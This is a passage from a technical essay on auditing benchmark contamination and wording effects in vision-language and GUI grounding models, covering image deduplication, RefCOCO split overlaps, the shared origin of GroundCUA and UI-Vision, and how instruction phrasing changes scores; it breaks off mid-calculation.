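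### Images: duplicates and shared sources

Developers usually find repeated images by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A cryptographic hash matches only if the files are identical. A perceptual hash summarises how an image looks, so it also catches resized or recompressed copies. Developers can find looser matches by comparing the features that a neural network extracts.

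*MMATR-X* (2026), which trains a model on satellite images, screens its training data with both kinds of hash and finds overlaps with one of its benchmarks. The training collection and the benchmark had both drawn on the same dataset of aircraft images, which was originally released with duplicates across its training and test sets. Both collections kept the original division but still inherited the leak. *MMATR-X* reports a score without the affected items beside the standard one. It also notes that many benchmarks don't publish coordinates or dates, so nobody can rule out that a model trained on other images of the same place.

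Radford and colleagues did a larger audit when they introduced CLIP. They built a duplicate detector, adjusted its threshold for each benchmark by looking at the matches, and divided each test set into overlapping and clean items. In 9 of 35 datasets they found no overlap, and the median was 2.2%. Overall accuracy rarely changed by more than 0.1 points when they removed the overlapping items. Simple arithmetic explains why the effect is usually small:

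full score − clean score = share of overlapping items × (score on overlapping items − score on clean items)

If 3% of items overlap with the training data and the system scores 20 points higher on them, the full score rises by only 0.6 points. The largest increase in CLIP's audit was also 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with 12.1% overlap.

The dataset with the most overlap, at 21.5%, tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, and the overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The captions in CLIP's training data often didn't mention the country, so having seen the photograph was little help. Radford and colleagues noted that they couldn't check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million training images, and that the overlapping items could be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, for example, many of the "duplicates" were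 black frames between scenes, which no model could classify.

A small share of a training corpus can contain a large share of a benchmark. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a search covering 62 evaluations flagged 0.19% of the training corpus, most of it matching benchmarks that share image sources with common training sets. In a corpus of 50 million documents, 0.19% would be 95,000 documents, enough to cover several benchmarks completely. The developers removed the matches, so this overlap isn't a problem for their own model, but an auditor should still ask what share of each benchmark had a match, as Radford and colleagues did.

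### The RefCOCO datasets

Shared images are a particular problem in referring-expression comprehension. The three standard datasets, RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, all take their photographs from COCO's 2014 training images but don't all split them the same way, so a photograph in RefCOCO's test split may be in RefCOCOg's training split. Anyone who combines the three training splits without checking will train on some of the test photographs.

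The overlap can include more than the photograph. Suppose the picture of two cups is in RefCOCOg's training split with the description "a white cup to the left of a plate", and in RefCOCO's test split with the phrase "left cup". A system trained on RefCOCOg has already been given the photograph, the correct box and a description that means nearly the same thing, so it can get the test item right without having learned anything about "left" that would help with a new picture.

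RefCOCOg has two divisions into training and validation splits. The older one assigns objects rather than photographs to the splits, so two objects from the same photograph can end up in different splits, and a system can train on photographs that are also used for validation. The later one keeps each photograph in a single split. Papers should therefore state which division they use.

A general detector trained on COCO's 2017 training set has also seen every photograph in all three RefCOCO test sets, with boxes around the objects. This is because the 2017 set contains all the 2014 training images, from which those test sets were drawn. The detector hasn't necessarily seen the phrases, so a good score can still show that it connects phrases to objects it was trained on. A claim of transfer to new photographs would need training data without those images.

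The check is easy because all three datasets keep COCO's image numbers. A developer can list every image in any of their validation or test splits and remove those images from the source data. The same images also need to be removed from collections that repackage COCO images. Li and colleagues found that one version of their phrase data contained some of COCO's 2017 validation images. For the model trained on that version, they reported only the score on COCO's separate test set.

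### Images that are merely similar

Removing duplicates from the training data still leaves images that resemble the test items. A system that does well on sketches of dogs because it trained on thousands of other dog sketches has done something useful, but it hasn't transferred from photographs to sketches.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first released in 2023. CLIP had done far better than models trained on ImageNet on sketches, artistic renditions and other unusual images. One explanation was that CLIP's web data contained more images like these. The researchers measured how close each test image was to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set. They then removed images from LAION, a public web collection, until the test images' nearest neighbours in LAION were no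 closer than those in ImageNet, and trained new CLIP models on the rest.

Accuracy fell on some of the test sets, but the new models still did much better than models trained on ImageNet. Similarity to the nearest training image therefore explains only part of CLIP's advantage. Something else about large and varied training data must also help.

However, that experiment removed only the closest matches, so many other sketches and paintings remained. In a 2024 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles. They trained CLIP models on natural photographs alone, tested them on renditions, and concluded that examples in the test style had accounted for a significant part of the original performance. The two results are compatible, because a web-trained model can benefit a good deal from having seen a style without needing a near copy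 of each test image. An audit of images should therefore report duplicates and say whether the source data contain the benchmark's general type of image.

All of these models were from the CLIP generation. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a current commercial model, because doing so requires access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain it.

### Applications and websites

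Screenshots are harder to audit than photographs because two screenshots of the same program can share every icon and menu without being duplicates. Opening a different document may change most of the pixels but leave the toolbar that contains the answer unchanged.

Medical researchers have the same problem when training and test images come from the same hospital. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines models that interpret microscope slides, many of them trained and tested on a public archive called The Cancer Genome Atlas. It measures overlap by patient case and by the institution that supplied the tissue. Overlap by institution was always higher, and it remained even where removing shared cases seemed to have worked. The audit also found traces of both kinds of overlap in the features extracted by two image encoders, and it found that several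 published models had inflated benchmark scores. For screens, the equivalent of the institution is the program or website.

What counts as a duplicate depends on the claim being tested. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) checks its split by hashing each complete record, including the messages and processed images, and each full sequence of past actions. The training and test data do not overlap on any of its five criteria. Individual screens and actions are deliberately allowed to recur, because the benchmark tests the ability to combine familiar parts. A developer could truthfully report zero duplicates from such an audit, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the screens were new.

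Success on a task can depend heavily on familiarity with the program. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to click the dodge tool in Photoshop. Even a person who sees and reads well will fail if they don't know what the tool's icon looks like. The researchers argue that such items encourage developers to collect data from the programs a benchmark covers.

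They also tested the effect on their own model. After training it on synthetic screens and other agent data, they fine-tuned it on clicking tasks in common software. The screenshots for these tasks came from web searches and may overlap with both ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 26.3% to 41.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 15.8% to 29.7% on UI-Vision. On CUActSpot, their own benchmark of 206 varied mouse actions that need little knowledge of particular software, the score fell from 44.4% to 36.5%. Within CUActSpot, the score for ordinary buttons and icons rose from 44.7% to 52.6%, but the model got worse at selecting text and working on images. The fine-tuning had taught it about certain programs and about clicking, but had weakened other skills.

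A large difference between a model's scores on two benchmarks is a reason to look at its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that many recent models score over 20 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than on UI-Vision, while the difference was 10 to 18 points for the older OS-Atlas and UGround models and 6.6 for GPT-5.4. They warn against treating these differences as direct evidence of overfitting, since the benchmarks cover different software and the models had different training data.

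The direct check is to list the benchmark's programs, mark the ones in the source data, and report accuracy separately for the two groups. Related programs complicate this because a model trained on LibreOffice has learned much of Microsoft Office's layout, and two online shops on different domains may use the same template.

### Annotation procedure: GroundCUA and UI-Vision

Two datasets can also share the people and rules that produced their labels. UI-Vision is closely related to a training set called GroundCUA. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe how they made GroundCUA, and much of the procedure matches the one Nayak and colleagues described for UI-Vision.

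| | UI-Vision (benchmark) | GroundCUA (training set) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 14 | 17, including 11 from UI-Vision |
| Programs | 83 | 87, all but four taken from UI-Vision |
| Recorded tasks | 450 | Over 10,000 |
| Choice of screenshots | The moment before a user's action | The same |
| Labels | A box around every visible element, 71 per screen on average | The same, 64 per screen on average |
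| Instructions | Basic, functional and spatial | Direct, functional and spatial |

Shared authors alone are weak evidence that two datasets have a common origin. Kaixin Li, the first author of ScreenSpot-Pro, also worked on GroundCUA, but ScreenSpot-Pro covers different programs and its tasks were collected differently. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) establishes a common origin for GroundCUA and UI-Vision. It describes a single data collection as the source of both, including UI-Vision's 450 demonstrations.

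GroundCUA and UI-Vision may share some screenshots. Feizi and colleagues write that they tried to minimise overlap, but that perfect separation isn't always possible because desktop software is repetitive and the annotations differ. Both datasets are public, so anyone can compare the images by hash. Feizi and colleagues call UI-Vision an in-domain benchmark for models trained on GroundCUA, and treat their other four benchmarks as out-of-domain.

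Later papers that train on this data need the same label. *PreView* (2026) trains on 50,000 GroundCUA screenshots, about 90% of the total, and includes UI-Vision among its five test benchmarks. A reader who sees only that UI-Vision has no training split could mistake *PreView*'s result on it for zero-shot transfer to unfamiliar software.

### What fine-tuning did in BiGrounder

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGrounder*, give an unusually clear example of a gain on only one benchmark. Their method trains a model to describe screen elements as well as find them. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B, only to predict locations from instructions. The data came from GroundCUA and from ScaleCUA, a larger open collection covering several platforms.

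| Benchmark | Before | After plain fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Vision | 26.9% | 39.7% | +12.8 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 59.3% | 59.4% | +0.1 |
| OSWorld-G-R (OSWorld-G with reworded instructions) | 65.3% | 65.2% | −0.1 |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | 81.2% | 79.8% | −1.4 |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 93.5% | 90.6% | −2.9 |

The average over the five benchmarks rose from 65.2% to 66.9%, which looks like a modest general improvement. Without UI-Vision, the average fell from 74.8% to 73.8%. (BiGrounder's full method, which adds reinforcement learning, did improve all five.)

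Scores on UI-Vision may have improved because it has the same origin as GroundCUA, and Feizi and colleagues' experiments fit this hypothesis. When they fine-tuned a small model on 100,000, 350,000 and 700,000 GroundCUA instructions, it scored 29.8%, 39.5% and 58.2% on UI-Vision, respectively. From the smallest to the largest amount, its score rose by 6.9 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, 7.6 on OSWorld-G and 3.0 on MMBench-GUI, but didn't improve on ScreenSpot-v2. Feizi and colleagues attribute the large gain on UI-Vision to its close match with GroundCUA's layouts and element styles.

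But there are complications. Shi and colleagues used only the part of GroundCUA that covers video and audio production, which made up about a fifth of their instruction-to-location data. That category has eight programs, such as Audacity and OBS Studio. If those eight supply a proportionate share of UI-Vision's items, they account for 8 ÷ 83, or about 10%. Suppose the model began at its average accuracy on them and finished with a perfect score. The gain over the whole benchmark would be:

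0.096 × (100 − 26.9) ≈ 7 points

The actual gain was 12.8 points, so familiarity with those programs can't explain all of it unless the benchmark has many more items from them than assumed here. The rest could come from annotation habits that all the programs share, from ScaleCUA, or from practice with the answer format. The format can matter a lot on UI-Vision. In Feizi and colleagues' tests, an older Qwen model scored 0.9% with its ordinary prompt and 16.5% with a prompt meant for agents, without any training.

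Another experiment by Feizi and colleagues also counts against a simple explanation. They briefly trained one small model with reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, one dataset at a time. Its UI-Vision score rose from 6.3% to 19.2% with GroundCUA, and to between 14.1% and 16.7% with the three datasets that don't come from the same collection as UI-Vision, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a shared origin. GroundCUA led the next best dataset by 2.5 points on UI-Vision and 3.2 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, so at that scale it had no special advantage on the benchmark that shares its origin.

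Shared origin probably explains much of the gain when a model trains on several hundred thousand GroundCUA instructions, but it remains a hypothesis for BiGrounder's plain fine-tuning. Two more training runs would test it, one with ScaleCUA alone and one replacing GroundCUA with an equal amount of data from unrelated desktop software. Accuracy for each UI-Vision program would also help, since a gain concentrated in the eight video and audio programs would suggest familiarity with the software, while an even gain would suggest something more general.

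Until someone does this, the safest practice is to report results with and without the related benchmark, as Feizi and colleagues do. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat the next best model of its size and training type by an average of 12.1 points across five benchmarks. Without UI-Vision, the related benchmark, the lead was 5.4 points, which is still substantial and is much better evidence of transfer.

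### Test inputs

Du and colleagues raised a model's score on ScreenSpot-v2 by training it on the test inputs and rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, even though this procedure adds no information about which answers are right.

The method works because a model's guesses on one item vary, and the most common guess is right more often than a guess picked at random. Suppose a model attempts "check shopping cart" 16 times and lands on the cart icon 11 times. Training rewards those 11 attempts, so the model picks the icon more reliably. If the 11 had landed on the wrong element, training would have reinforced the mistake. The method therefore helps on items where the model is usually right but inconsistent, and hurts where it is consistently wrong. A benchmark on which the model already scores 80% has many more items of the first kind.

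"No labels used" is a weaker condition than "unseen". It means only that the developers withheld the correct answers during training. The system may still have been trained on the benchmark's inputs, including the screens, programs and phrasings that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

To test whether adaptation also helps on programs the system wasn't adapted on, a tester can adapt it on half of the benchmark's programs and score both halves. If accuracy rises by 5 points on the half used for adaptation and 1 point on the other, most of the benefit is specific to the programs used for adaptation.

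Processing one item several times is less of a problem. A procedure that crops the screenshot around a likely target and runs the model again on the crop takes more computing time, but it uses only the current item and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so later items are still new to the model. The auditor needs to check whether anything learned from one test item carries over to the next.

### Test answers

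The most serious exposure is to the answers themselves. The first check is to read the developers' list of training data. The list for GTA1, a GUI grounding model, includes UI-Vision, a benchmark without a separate training portion. GTA1's scores on UI-Vision therefore shouldn't count as zero-shot transfer, whichever of the benchmark's annotations the developers used.

The effect seems to have been small, however. In Feizi and colleagues' comparison, GTA1-7B scored 25.7% on UI-Vision, 4.9 points more than its base model. It gained between 2.1 and 4.0 points on the other four benchmarks. Models fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of GroundCUA instructions score over 58% on UI-Vision, although GroundCUA is nominally a different dataset. A list of sources doesn't show how much of each source the developers used or how often they trained the model on it, so an auditor can't infer the size of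 the advantage from a dataset's name alone.

The second check is to search the source data for the test items, by both instruction text and image. The items may be there even if nobody meant to include them, because large collections absorb other datasets, as happened with ScreenSpot. A text search misses paraphrases and translations, and an image search misses screenshots that someone has cropped or annotated for a tutorial.

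For commercial models, outsiders can't do either check and have to test the model's behaviour. One way is to alter the items so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. If a tester adds a strip 200 pixels wide to the left of a screenshot, every element moves right by that amount, and a model that has stored the original coordinates will click where the button used to be. This detects only literal memorisation, because a model that learned from the leaked item what the dodge tool looks like will still find it in the altered screenshot.

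A better test is to collect new items after the model's training ended, by photographing new scenes or capturing new tasks in the same programs, using the benchmark's own procedure. If the model scores as well on the new items as on the old ones, leaked answers are unlikely to have mattered much. If it scores lower, the tester must first check that the new items aren't harder, for example by giving both sets to a model released before the benchmark was public. ScreenSpot-Pro's items have been online since early 2025, so for the general models that now score around 90% on it, results on a new set would be more informative than a more precise score on the old one.

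## How the wording of test items changes the score

A system can lose points on a new benchmark because the annotators' phrasing is unlike its training text, even if the pictures are familiar. RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg are useful for studying this effect because all three describe objects in COCO photographs, but their annotators worked under different rules.

### Three ways to describe one cup

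The phrases in RefCOCO come from a two-player game. One player sees a photograph with an object marked and types a phrase for it. The other sees the phrase and the unmarked photograph, and has to click on the right object. Long descriptions waste time, so players tend to type just enough for their partner to succeed. If there are two cups on a table, "left cup" or just "left" is enough. RefCOCO+ comes from the same game with location words forbidden, so the player has to write something like "white cup". For RefCOCOg, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, wrote descriptions without a partner. Their descriptions were longer, such as "a white cup to the left of a plate".

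The sizes and average lengths in this table are from Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *KOSMOS-2*. The phrases for the cup are invented.

| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Two-player game | Same game, no location words | One writer, no partner |
| Phrase for the left cup | "left cup" | "white cup" | "a white cup to the left of a plate" |
| Average length | 3.6 words | 3.5 words | 8.4 words |
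| Photographs | 19,994 | 19,992 | 26,711 |
| Objects described | 50,000 | 49,856 | 54,822 |
| Phrases | 142,209 | 141,564 | 85,474 |

RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ are almost identical in size, so differences in score between them are probably due mostly to the ban on location words. RefCOCOg is harder to compare with them because it has more photographs and fewer described objects in each, about 2.1 against 2.5. *Understanding Synonymous Referring Expressions via Contrastive Features* (Chen, Tsai and Yang, 2021) describes two special test sets for RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, testA with photographs of several people and testB with photographs of several objects of other kinds. Such pictures are hard whatever the phrasing, because the system has to tell similar things apart.

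One well-known zero-shot model did best on the dataset with the longest phrases. Yet *Referring Expression Comprehension* (Qiao, Deng and Wu, 2020), a survey of early methods, lists length among the difficulties of the task, because a longer phrase gives a system more to process and may require more steps of reasoning.

### Kosmos-2 and "left bottom"

Kosmos-2 is a Microsoft model from 2023 with 1.6 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues trained it to link phrases to boxes, then tested it on all three datasets without fine-tuning it on any of them. The table compares its accuracy on the validation sets with that of FIBER, which other researchers had fine-tuned for these benchmarks.

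| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2, zero-shot | 52.3% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| FIBER, fine-tuned | 90.7% | 85.7% | 87.1% |
| Difference | 38.4 | 40.3 | 26.5 |

In the same comparison, four fine-tuned models (FIBER, UNITER, MDETR and OFA) did better on RefCOCO than on RefCOCO+ or RefCOCOg, while Kosmos-2, tested zero-shot, did best on RefCOCOg. The datasets' order of difficulty therefore depends on what the system was trained on.

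Peng and colleagues blame the short phrases that players typed, such as "left bottom". Their training data make this plausible, though the problem can't be length alone. They took captions from the web, used a parser to extract the noun phrases, and used a detector such as GLIP to draw a box for each one. For the caption "a dog in a field of flowers", the procedure first extracted "a dog", "a field" and "flowers", then extended "a dog" to the whole phrase and discarded the shorter ones. The resulting 115 million phrases average 4.7 words, which is closer to RefCOCO's 3.6 than to RefCOCOg's 8.4. But because the procedure starts from nouns, nearly all of the phrases must contain a noun for a visible thing, which "left bottom" lacks.

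The results on RefCOCO+ suggest that location shorthand isn't the only cause of Kosmos-2's lower scores. Its players couldn't write "left bottom", yet Kosmos-2 scored lower there than on RefCOCO and was slightly further behind FIBER. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ both have terse phrases, and their designers chose the photographs in the same way. Either feature could explain why Kosmos-2 did worse on both than on RefCOCOg.

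Another result from Peng and colleagues fits the idea that caption-like text helps. On Flickr30k Entities, where the phrases come from full captions, Kosmos-2's top answer was right for 78.7% of the test phrases, only 8.7 points behind FIBER. However, that test is also easier because the model received the caption words that came before each phrase, and if a phrase had several correct boxes, any of them counted.

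The best check would hold the objects constant. RefCOCO and RefCOCOg both draw on COCO's labelled objects, so a tester can find objects that both datasets describe and run the model on each object with both phrases. If Kosmos-2 scored 53% with the RefCOCO phrases and 60% with the RefCOCOg phrases, the phrases would account for the whole 7-point difference, because the photographs and correct boxes are the same. Scores of 57% and 58% would suggest that RefCOCOg's advantage came mainly from easier objects. A 7-point difference wouldn't show that terse wording itself is harder for the model, though. "A white cup to the left of a plate" mentions the colour and the plate, which "left cup" does not, and the model may be using those extra clues.

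### Telling a harder dataset from a failure to transfer

*Towards Generalizable Referring Image Segmentation via Target Prompt and Visual Coherence* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports a complete set of results for training on one dataset and testing on the others. The task is segmentation, in which the model marks the described object's pixels instead of drawing a box. The score is mean IoU, computed on pixels and averaged over all items, so it isn't comparable with Kosmos-2's accuracy. The fourth dataset, ReferIt, comes from the same two-player game and allows location words, but its photographs are from another collection and cover 238 categories, compared with COCO's 80.

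The table gives the scores of a standard model called LAVT on the three RefCOCO validation sets and ReferIt's test set.

| Trained on | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | ReferIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 74.5 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| RefCOCO+ | 64.9 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 32.1 |
| RefCOCOg | 66.2 | 55.9 | 63.6 | 32.0 |
| ReferIt | 54.2 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 63.0 |

The natural way to read such a table is along a row. The model trained on RefCOCO falls from 74.5 on its own dataset to 60.6 on RefCOCO+, and it is tempting to call the whole 13.9 points a failure to generalise. But a model trained on RefCOCO+ itself reaches only 65.8 there. The drop therefore has two parts:

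74.5 − 60.6 = (74.5 − 65.8) + (65.8 − 60.6) = 8.7 + 5.2

RefCOCO+ is 8.7 points harder even for a model trained on it, so the remaining 5.2 points are the loss from transfer. The reader has to find that loss by comparing scores down a column, where the test set stays the same.

Comparing scores down the columns instead of along the rows makes the RefCOCO model's transfer look better and the RefCOCOg model's look worse. The RefCOCO model scores 11 points lower on RefCOCOg than on its own dataset, but it nearly matches the model trained on RefCOCOg, so it lost almost nothing in transfer. (RefCOCO has many more training phrases, and photographs shared between the datasets' splits may also have helped.) The RefCOCOg model scores 8.3 points lower on RefCOCO than the model trained there. This loss doesn't show along the row because RefCOCO is easier, and the RefCOCOg model scores higher on it than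 on its own dataset.

RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ have nearly the same number of photographs and phrases, but RefCOCO's players could use location words, as ReferIt's could, while RefCOCO+'s players could not. On ReferIt, the model trained on RefCOCO scored 39.3 and the one trained on RefCOCO+ scored 32.1. Seeing location words in training therefore added about 7 points on a dataset with different photographs and many unfamiliar categories. The RefCOCO model still scored 23.7 points below the one trained on ReferIt, a much larger gap, so most of the remaining loss must have other causes, and the new photographs and categories are the obvious ones.

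Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the wording problem. In both training and testing, they used a parser to find the main noun in each phrase and repeated it in a fixed sentence, so that "a white cup to the left of a plate" became "a white cup to the left of a plate. It is a cup". This raised the scores of a model trained on RefCOCOg by an average of 2.9 points on RefCOCO's sets and 4.2 on RefCOCO+'s, but by only about 1.4 on ReferIt. They then changed how the model handles the image, which added about 3.3 points on ReferIt and 1.2 to 1.3 on the other two. The wording fix therefore helped most on the datasets that differ from RefCOCOg mainly in wording, and the image fix helped most on the one whose pictures differ too. Because the added sentence gives the model no new information, the gains from the wording fix are better evidence for an effect of phrasing than the comparison of short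 and long descriptions. The fix wouldn't help with "left bottom", which has no object noun to repeat.

Training on several styles at once doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2021, Chen and colleagues trained a model on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and a version of RefCOCOg with its splits rearranged to prevent overlap. This gave the model more phrases than training on one dataset, but its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.2% on RefCOCO's validation set and from 64.3% to 63.4% on RefCOCO+'s. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the great variety of language. The variety became useful when they changed the training objective so that different phrases for the same object, such as "left cup" and "a white cup to the left of a plate", produced similar internal features. The jointly trained model then reached 82.4% and 70.6%. The models are old, but mixing datasets still doesn't guarantee that a model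 will handle every style.

### Transfer outside the RefCOCO family

Larger changes in the data lower scores more, but it is harder to say what caused the loss. Chen and colleagues tested their RefCOCO models on Ref-Reasoning, a dataset with new photographs and phrases that a program generated from lists of objects and relationships. A model trained on Ref-Reasoning scored 76.4%, 57.4% and 50.8% on phrases involving one, two and three objects. The same model trained on RefCOCOg scored 50.3%, 31.4% and 26.2%, about 25 points lower on each. Because the gap did not grow with the number of objects, the new photographs, the machine-written style or both seem to have caused more of the loss than long chains of objects did, although the gap did grow as a share of the score.

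In a more recent example, Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (*PROVE*, 2026) used gRefCOCO to train a small add-on for CLIP. This dataset extends the RefCOCO style to phrases that match several objects or none. They compared the add-on with methods that extract locations from CLIP without training in finding objects. The table shows how often each method's strongest response fell on the right object.

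| | gRefCOCO, people | Flickr30k Entities | PhraseCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVE, trained on gRefCOCO | 85.5% | 76.4% | 51.2% |
| Grad-ECLIP, no such training | 55.2% | 82.0% | 58.6% |
| CLIP-Surgery, no such training | 49.5% | 82.2% | 63.0% |

PROVE was 30 points ahead on gRefCOCO, the dataset it trained on, but behind on Flickr30k Entities and PhraseCut. PROVE takes Grad-ECLIP's output as one of its inputs, so on those two datasets training had made the strongest response less accurate than the map it started from. On a measure of overlap, however, PROVE still led on Flickr30k Entities, with 52.7% against 45.7% for CLIP-Surgery. Nautiyal and colleagues warn that much of the lead on gRefCOCO reflects training on its labels. The reversal can't be attributed to wording, because the phrases, photographs and labelling rules all differ between these datasets. But it shows that a method's rank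 on the dataset it trained on can fail to predict its rank elsewhere.

Some recent papers claim transfer without reporting a transfer score for a full dataset. Dalaq and Behzad (2026), in *Spatio-Semantic Expert Routing Architecture with Mixture-of-Experts for Referring Image Segmentation*, claim strong zero-shot generalisation across the RefCOCO family. Their model does well on the datasets it trained on, with a mean IoU of 76.5 on RefCOCO and 70.4 on RefCOCO+. For transfer, they show only selected photographs with the predicted regions drawn on them and an IoU for each. These show that the model sometimes succeeds, as any reasonable model does. LAVT scored 60.6 on RefCOCO+ after training on RefCOCO, so it would also have many successes to show. Dalaq and Behzad had already run their model on the other datasets and needed only to report the average over every item.

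### Short instructions and long descriptions on screens

Wording also affects scores in GUI grounding, enough to change which model comes first. In *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models twice on the same screenshots. In one run, the models received each benchmark's own instructions. In the other, they received longer descriptions of the target's function, position and appearance, which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote from the screenshot and the original instruction. For "check shopping cart", the longer version might read "opens the basket; in the top right corner of the page; a small outline of a trolley".

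The table shows click accuracy first with the benchmark's wording and then with o4-mini's wording. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since scored higher.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Ground-7B | 83.8 → 93.4 | 43.2 → 55.0 | 27.2 → 36.2 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 91.6 → 93.0 | 35.7 → 40.6 | 17.6 → 27.8 |
| UGround-7B | 76.1 → 89.0 | 16.5 → 23.7 | 8.8 → 19.7 |
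| OS-Atlas-7B | 84.1 → 84.7 | 18.9 → 21.1 | 9.0 → 13.8 |
| OS-Atlas-4B | 71.9 → 57.4 | 3.7 → 2.0 | not tested |
| SeeClick | 55.1 → 53.5 | 1.1 → 1.2 | 5.4 → 4.5 |

On ScreenSpot-v2, Phi-Ground-7B ranked seventh of the ten models with the benchmark's instructions and first with the longer text. Its score rose by 9.6 points, which is far too large a change to be noise, although its lead over UI-TARS-7B is only 0.4 points, or about five items. OS-Atlas-4B lost 14.5 points with the longer text on the same screenshots.

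One explanation is that a model does best on text like its training text. Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-Ground entirely on descriptions of function, position and appearance, which GPT-4o wrote when shown the correct box. o4-mini's text has the same three parts, unlike benchmark instructions such as "check shopping cart". The other models partly fit this pattern. UGround, which was also trained on AI-written descriptions, gained 12.9 points, while SeeClick, which was trained on short labels from web page code, lost 1.6.

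The wording of the training instructions explains the results of the two OS-Atlas models less well. Their developers trained both on the same instructions, yet the longer text slightly raised the score of the larger model, which is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, and greatly lowered the score of the smaller one, which is built on InternVL2-4B. How well a model handles an unfamiliar style therefore probably depends on its earlier training and size as well as on the phrases used to train it to click.

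The other explanation is that the longer text makes the task easier. o4-mini has seen the screenshot, so it can work out which element the user wants and tell the second model where it is. The second model then has to find the described element but not interpret the request. For example, UI-Vision's spatial items require a model to find one element and then move to its neighbour, but o4-mini can simply describe the neighbour. Phi-Ground-7B's accuracy on these items rose from 7.6% to 20.5%.

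Added information should help every model that can read the text, whereas matching the training style should help Phi-Ground most. On UI-Vision as a whole, Phi-Ground-7B gained 9.0 points, UI-TARS-7B 10.2 and UGround-7B 10.9, so there is no sign of a special advantage for Phi-Ground. On ScreenSpot-v2, Phi-Ground-7B gained far more than UI-TARS-7B, but it also started with more errors, so the share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. Phi-Ground-7B's error rate fell by 59% (from 16.2% to 6.6%), UGround-7B's by 54% and UI-TARS-7B's by 17% (from 8.4% to 7.0%). This is consistent with a benefit from matching the training style on ScreenSpot-v2, but added information alone explains the UI-Vision results well enough.

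Zhang and colleagues clearly label the two conditions and call the one with longer instructions the "agent setting". The 93.4% needs that label when quoted because it comes from o4-mini and Phi-Ground-7B working together. Anyone who uses Phi-Ground-7B alone, with instructions like the benchmark's, should expect something nearer 83.8%. The higher figure is still legitimate, since many agents do use a large model to plan each step and write a description for a smaller one. The right score to use is the one from the condition whose wording resembles what the model will receive in the product.

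### Training on what users ask for

An experiment in *UI-E2I-Synth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of matching the training text to the test. GPT-4o writes the training text, starting from an element's type and visible text, which come from the page's code. It first writes a description of the element, such as "the search box at the top of the page". It then plays the part of a user, chooses an action, and combines the action and the description into an instruction, such as "type 'train times' in the search box at the top of the page".

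Liu and colleagues stopped this process at different stages, took 500,000 training examples from each, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same small model on each set. They tested the resulting models on ScreenSpot, whose items are instructions.

| Training text | ScreenSpot accuracy |
|---|---|
| User instructions | 65.8% |
| Descriptions of elements | 54.3% |
| Element type and visible text only | 46.9% |

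Training on instructions instead of descriptions added 11.5 points, although the instructions contain little more information about the target. The test items stayed the same, so this gain did not come from an easier test. The largest differences were on icons. On desktop screens, the model trained on descriptions scored 18.6% on icons and the one trained on instructions scored 42.9%, while on text targets they scored 84.0% and 93.3%. If the instruction contains a word printed on the button, a model can match the two in almost any style of sentence, but it can't do this with an icon. Liu and colleagues report only one training run for each kind of text, and all the runs used a 4-billion-parameter model that is now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

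The experiment also suggests another interpretation of Phi-Ground's low rank with ordinary instructions. Its developers trained it on descriptions because they expected another model to supply them at test time, so scoring it on ScreenSpot-v2's own wording tests it outside its intended use. That is a legitimate transfer test, but it tests a change of wording as well as a change of screens.

### Instructions that don't name the target

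Instructions also differ in how directly they point to their target. Liu and colleagues call an instruction explicit if it refers to an obvious feature of the element, such as the word on a button ("Click Save"). An implicit instruction refers instead to what the element does ("keep the changes to this file") or how it relates to its neighbours. Their benchmark, UI-I2E-Bench, has 1,477 instructions, 63% of them implicit.

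| System | Explicit | Implicit | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGround | 65.8% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| OmniParser with GPT-4o | 54.3% | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 63.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| UI-I2E-VLM-7B, trained on Liu and colleagues' instructions | 72.0% | 67.9% | 69.5% |

UGround and OmniParser look almost equal overall, but their strengths are different. OmniParser is a tool that lists the elements on a screen, and GPT-4o then chooses among them, so the combination interprets indirect requests well and often fails to locate the target. UGround is better at finding what an instruction names. Which of them comes first depends on the benchmark's mixture of instructions. If p is the share of implicit ones, UGround's expected score is 65.8 − 18.7p and OmniParser's is 54.3 − 1.9p. The two are equal when

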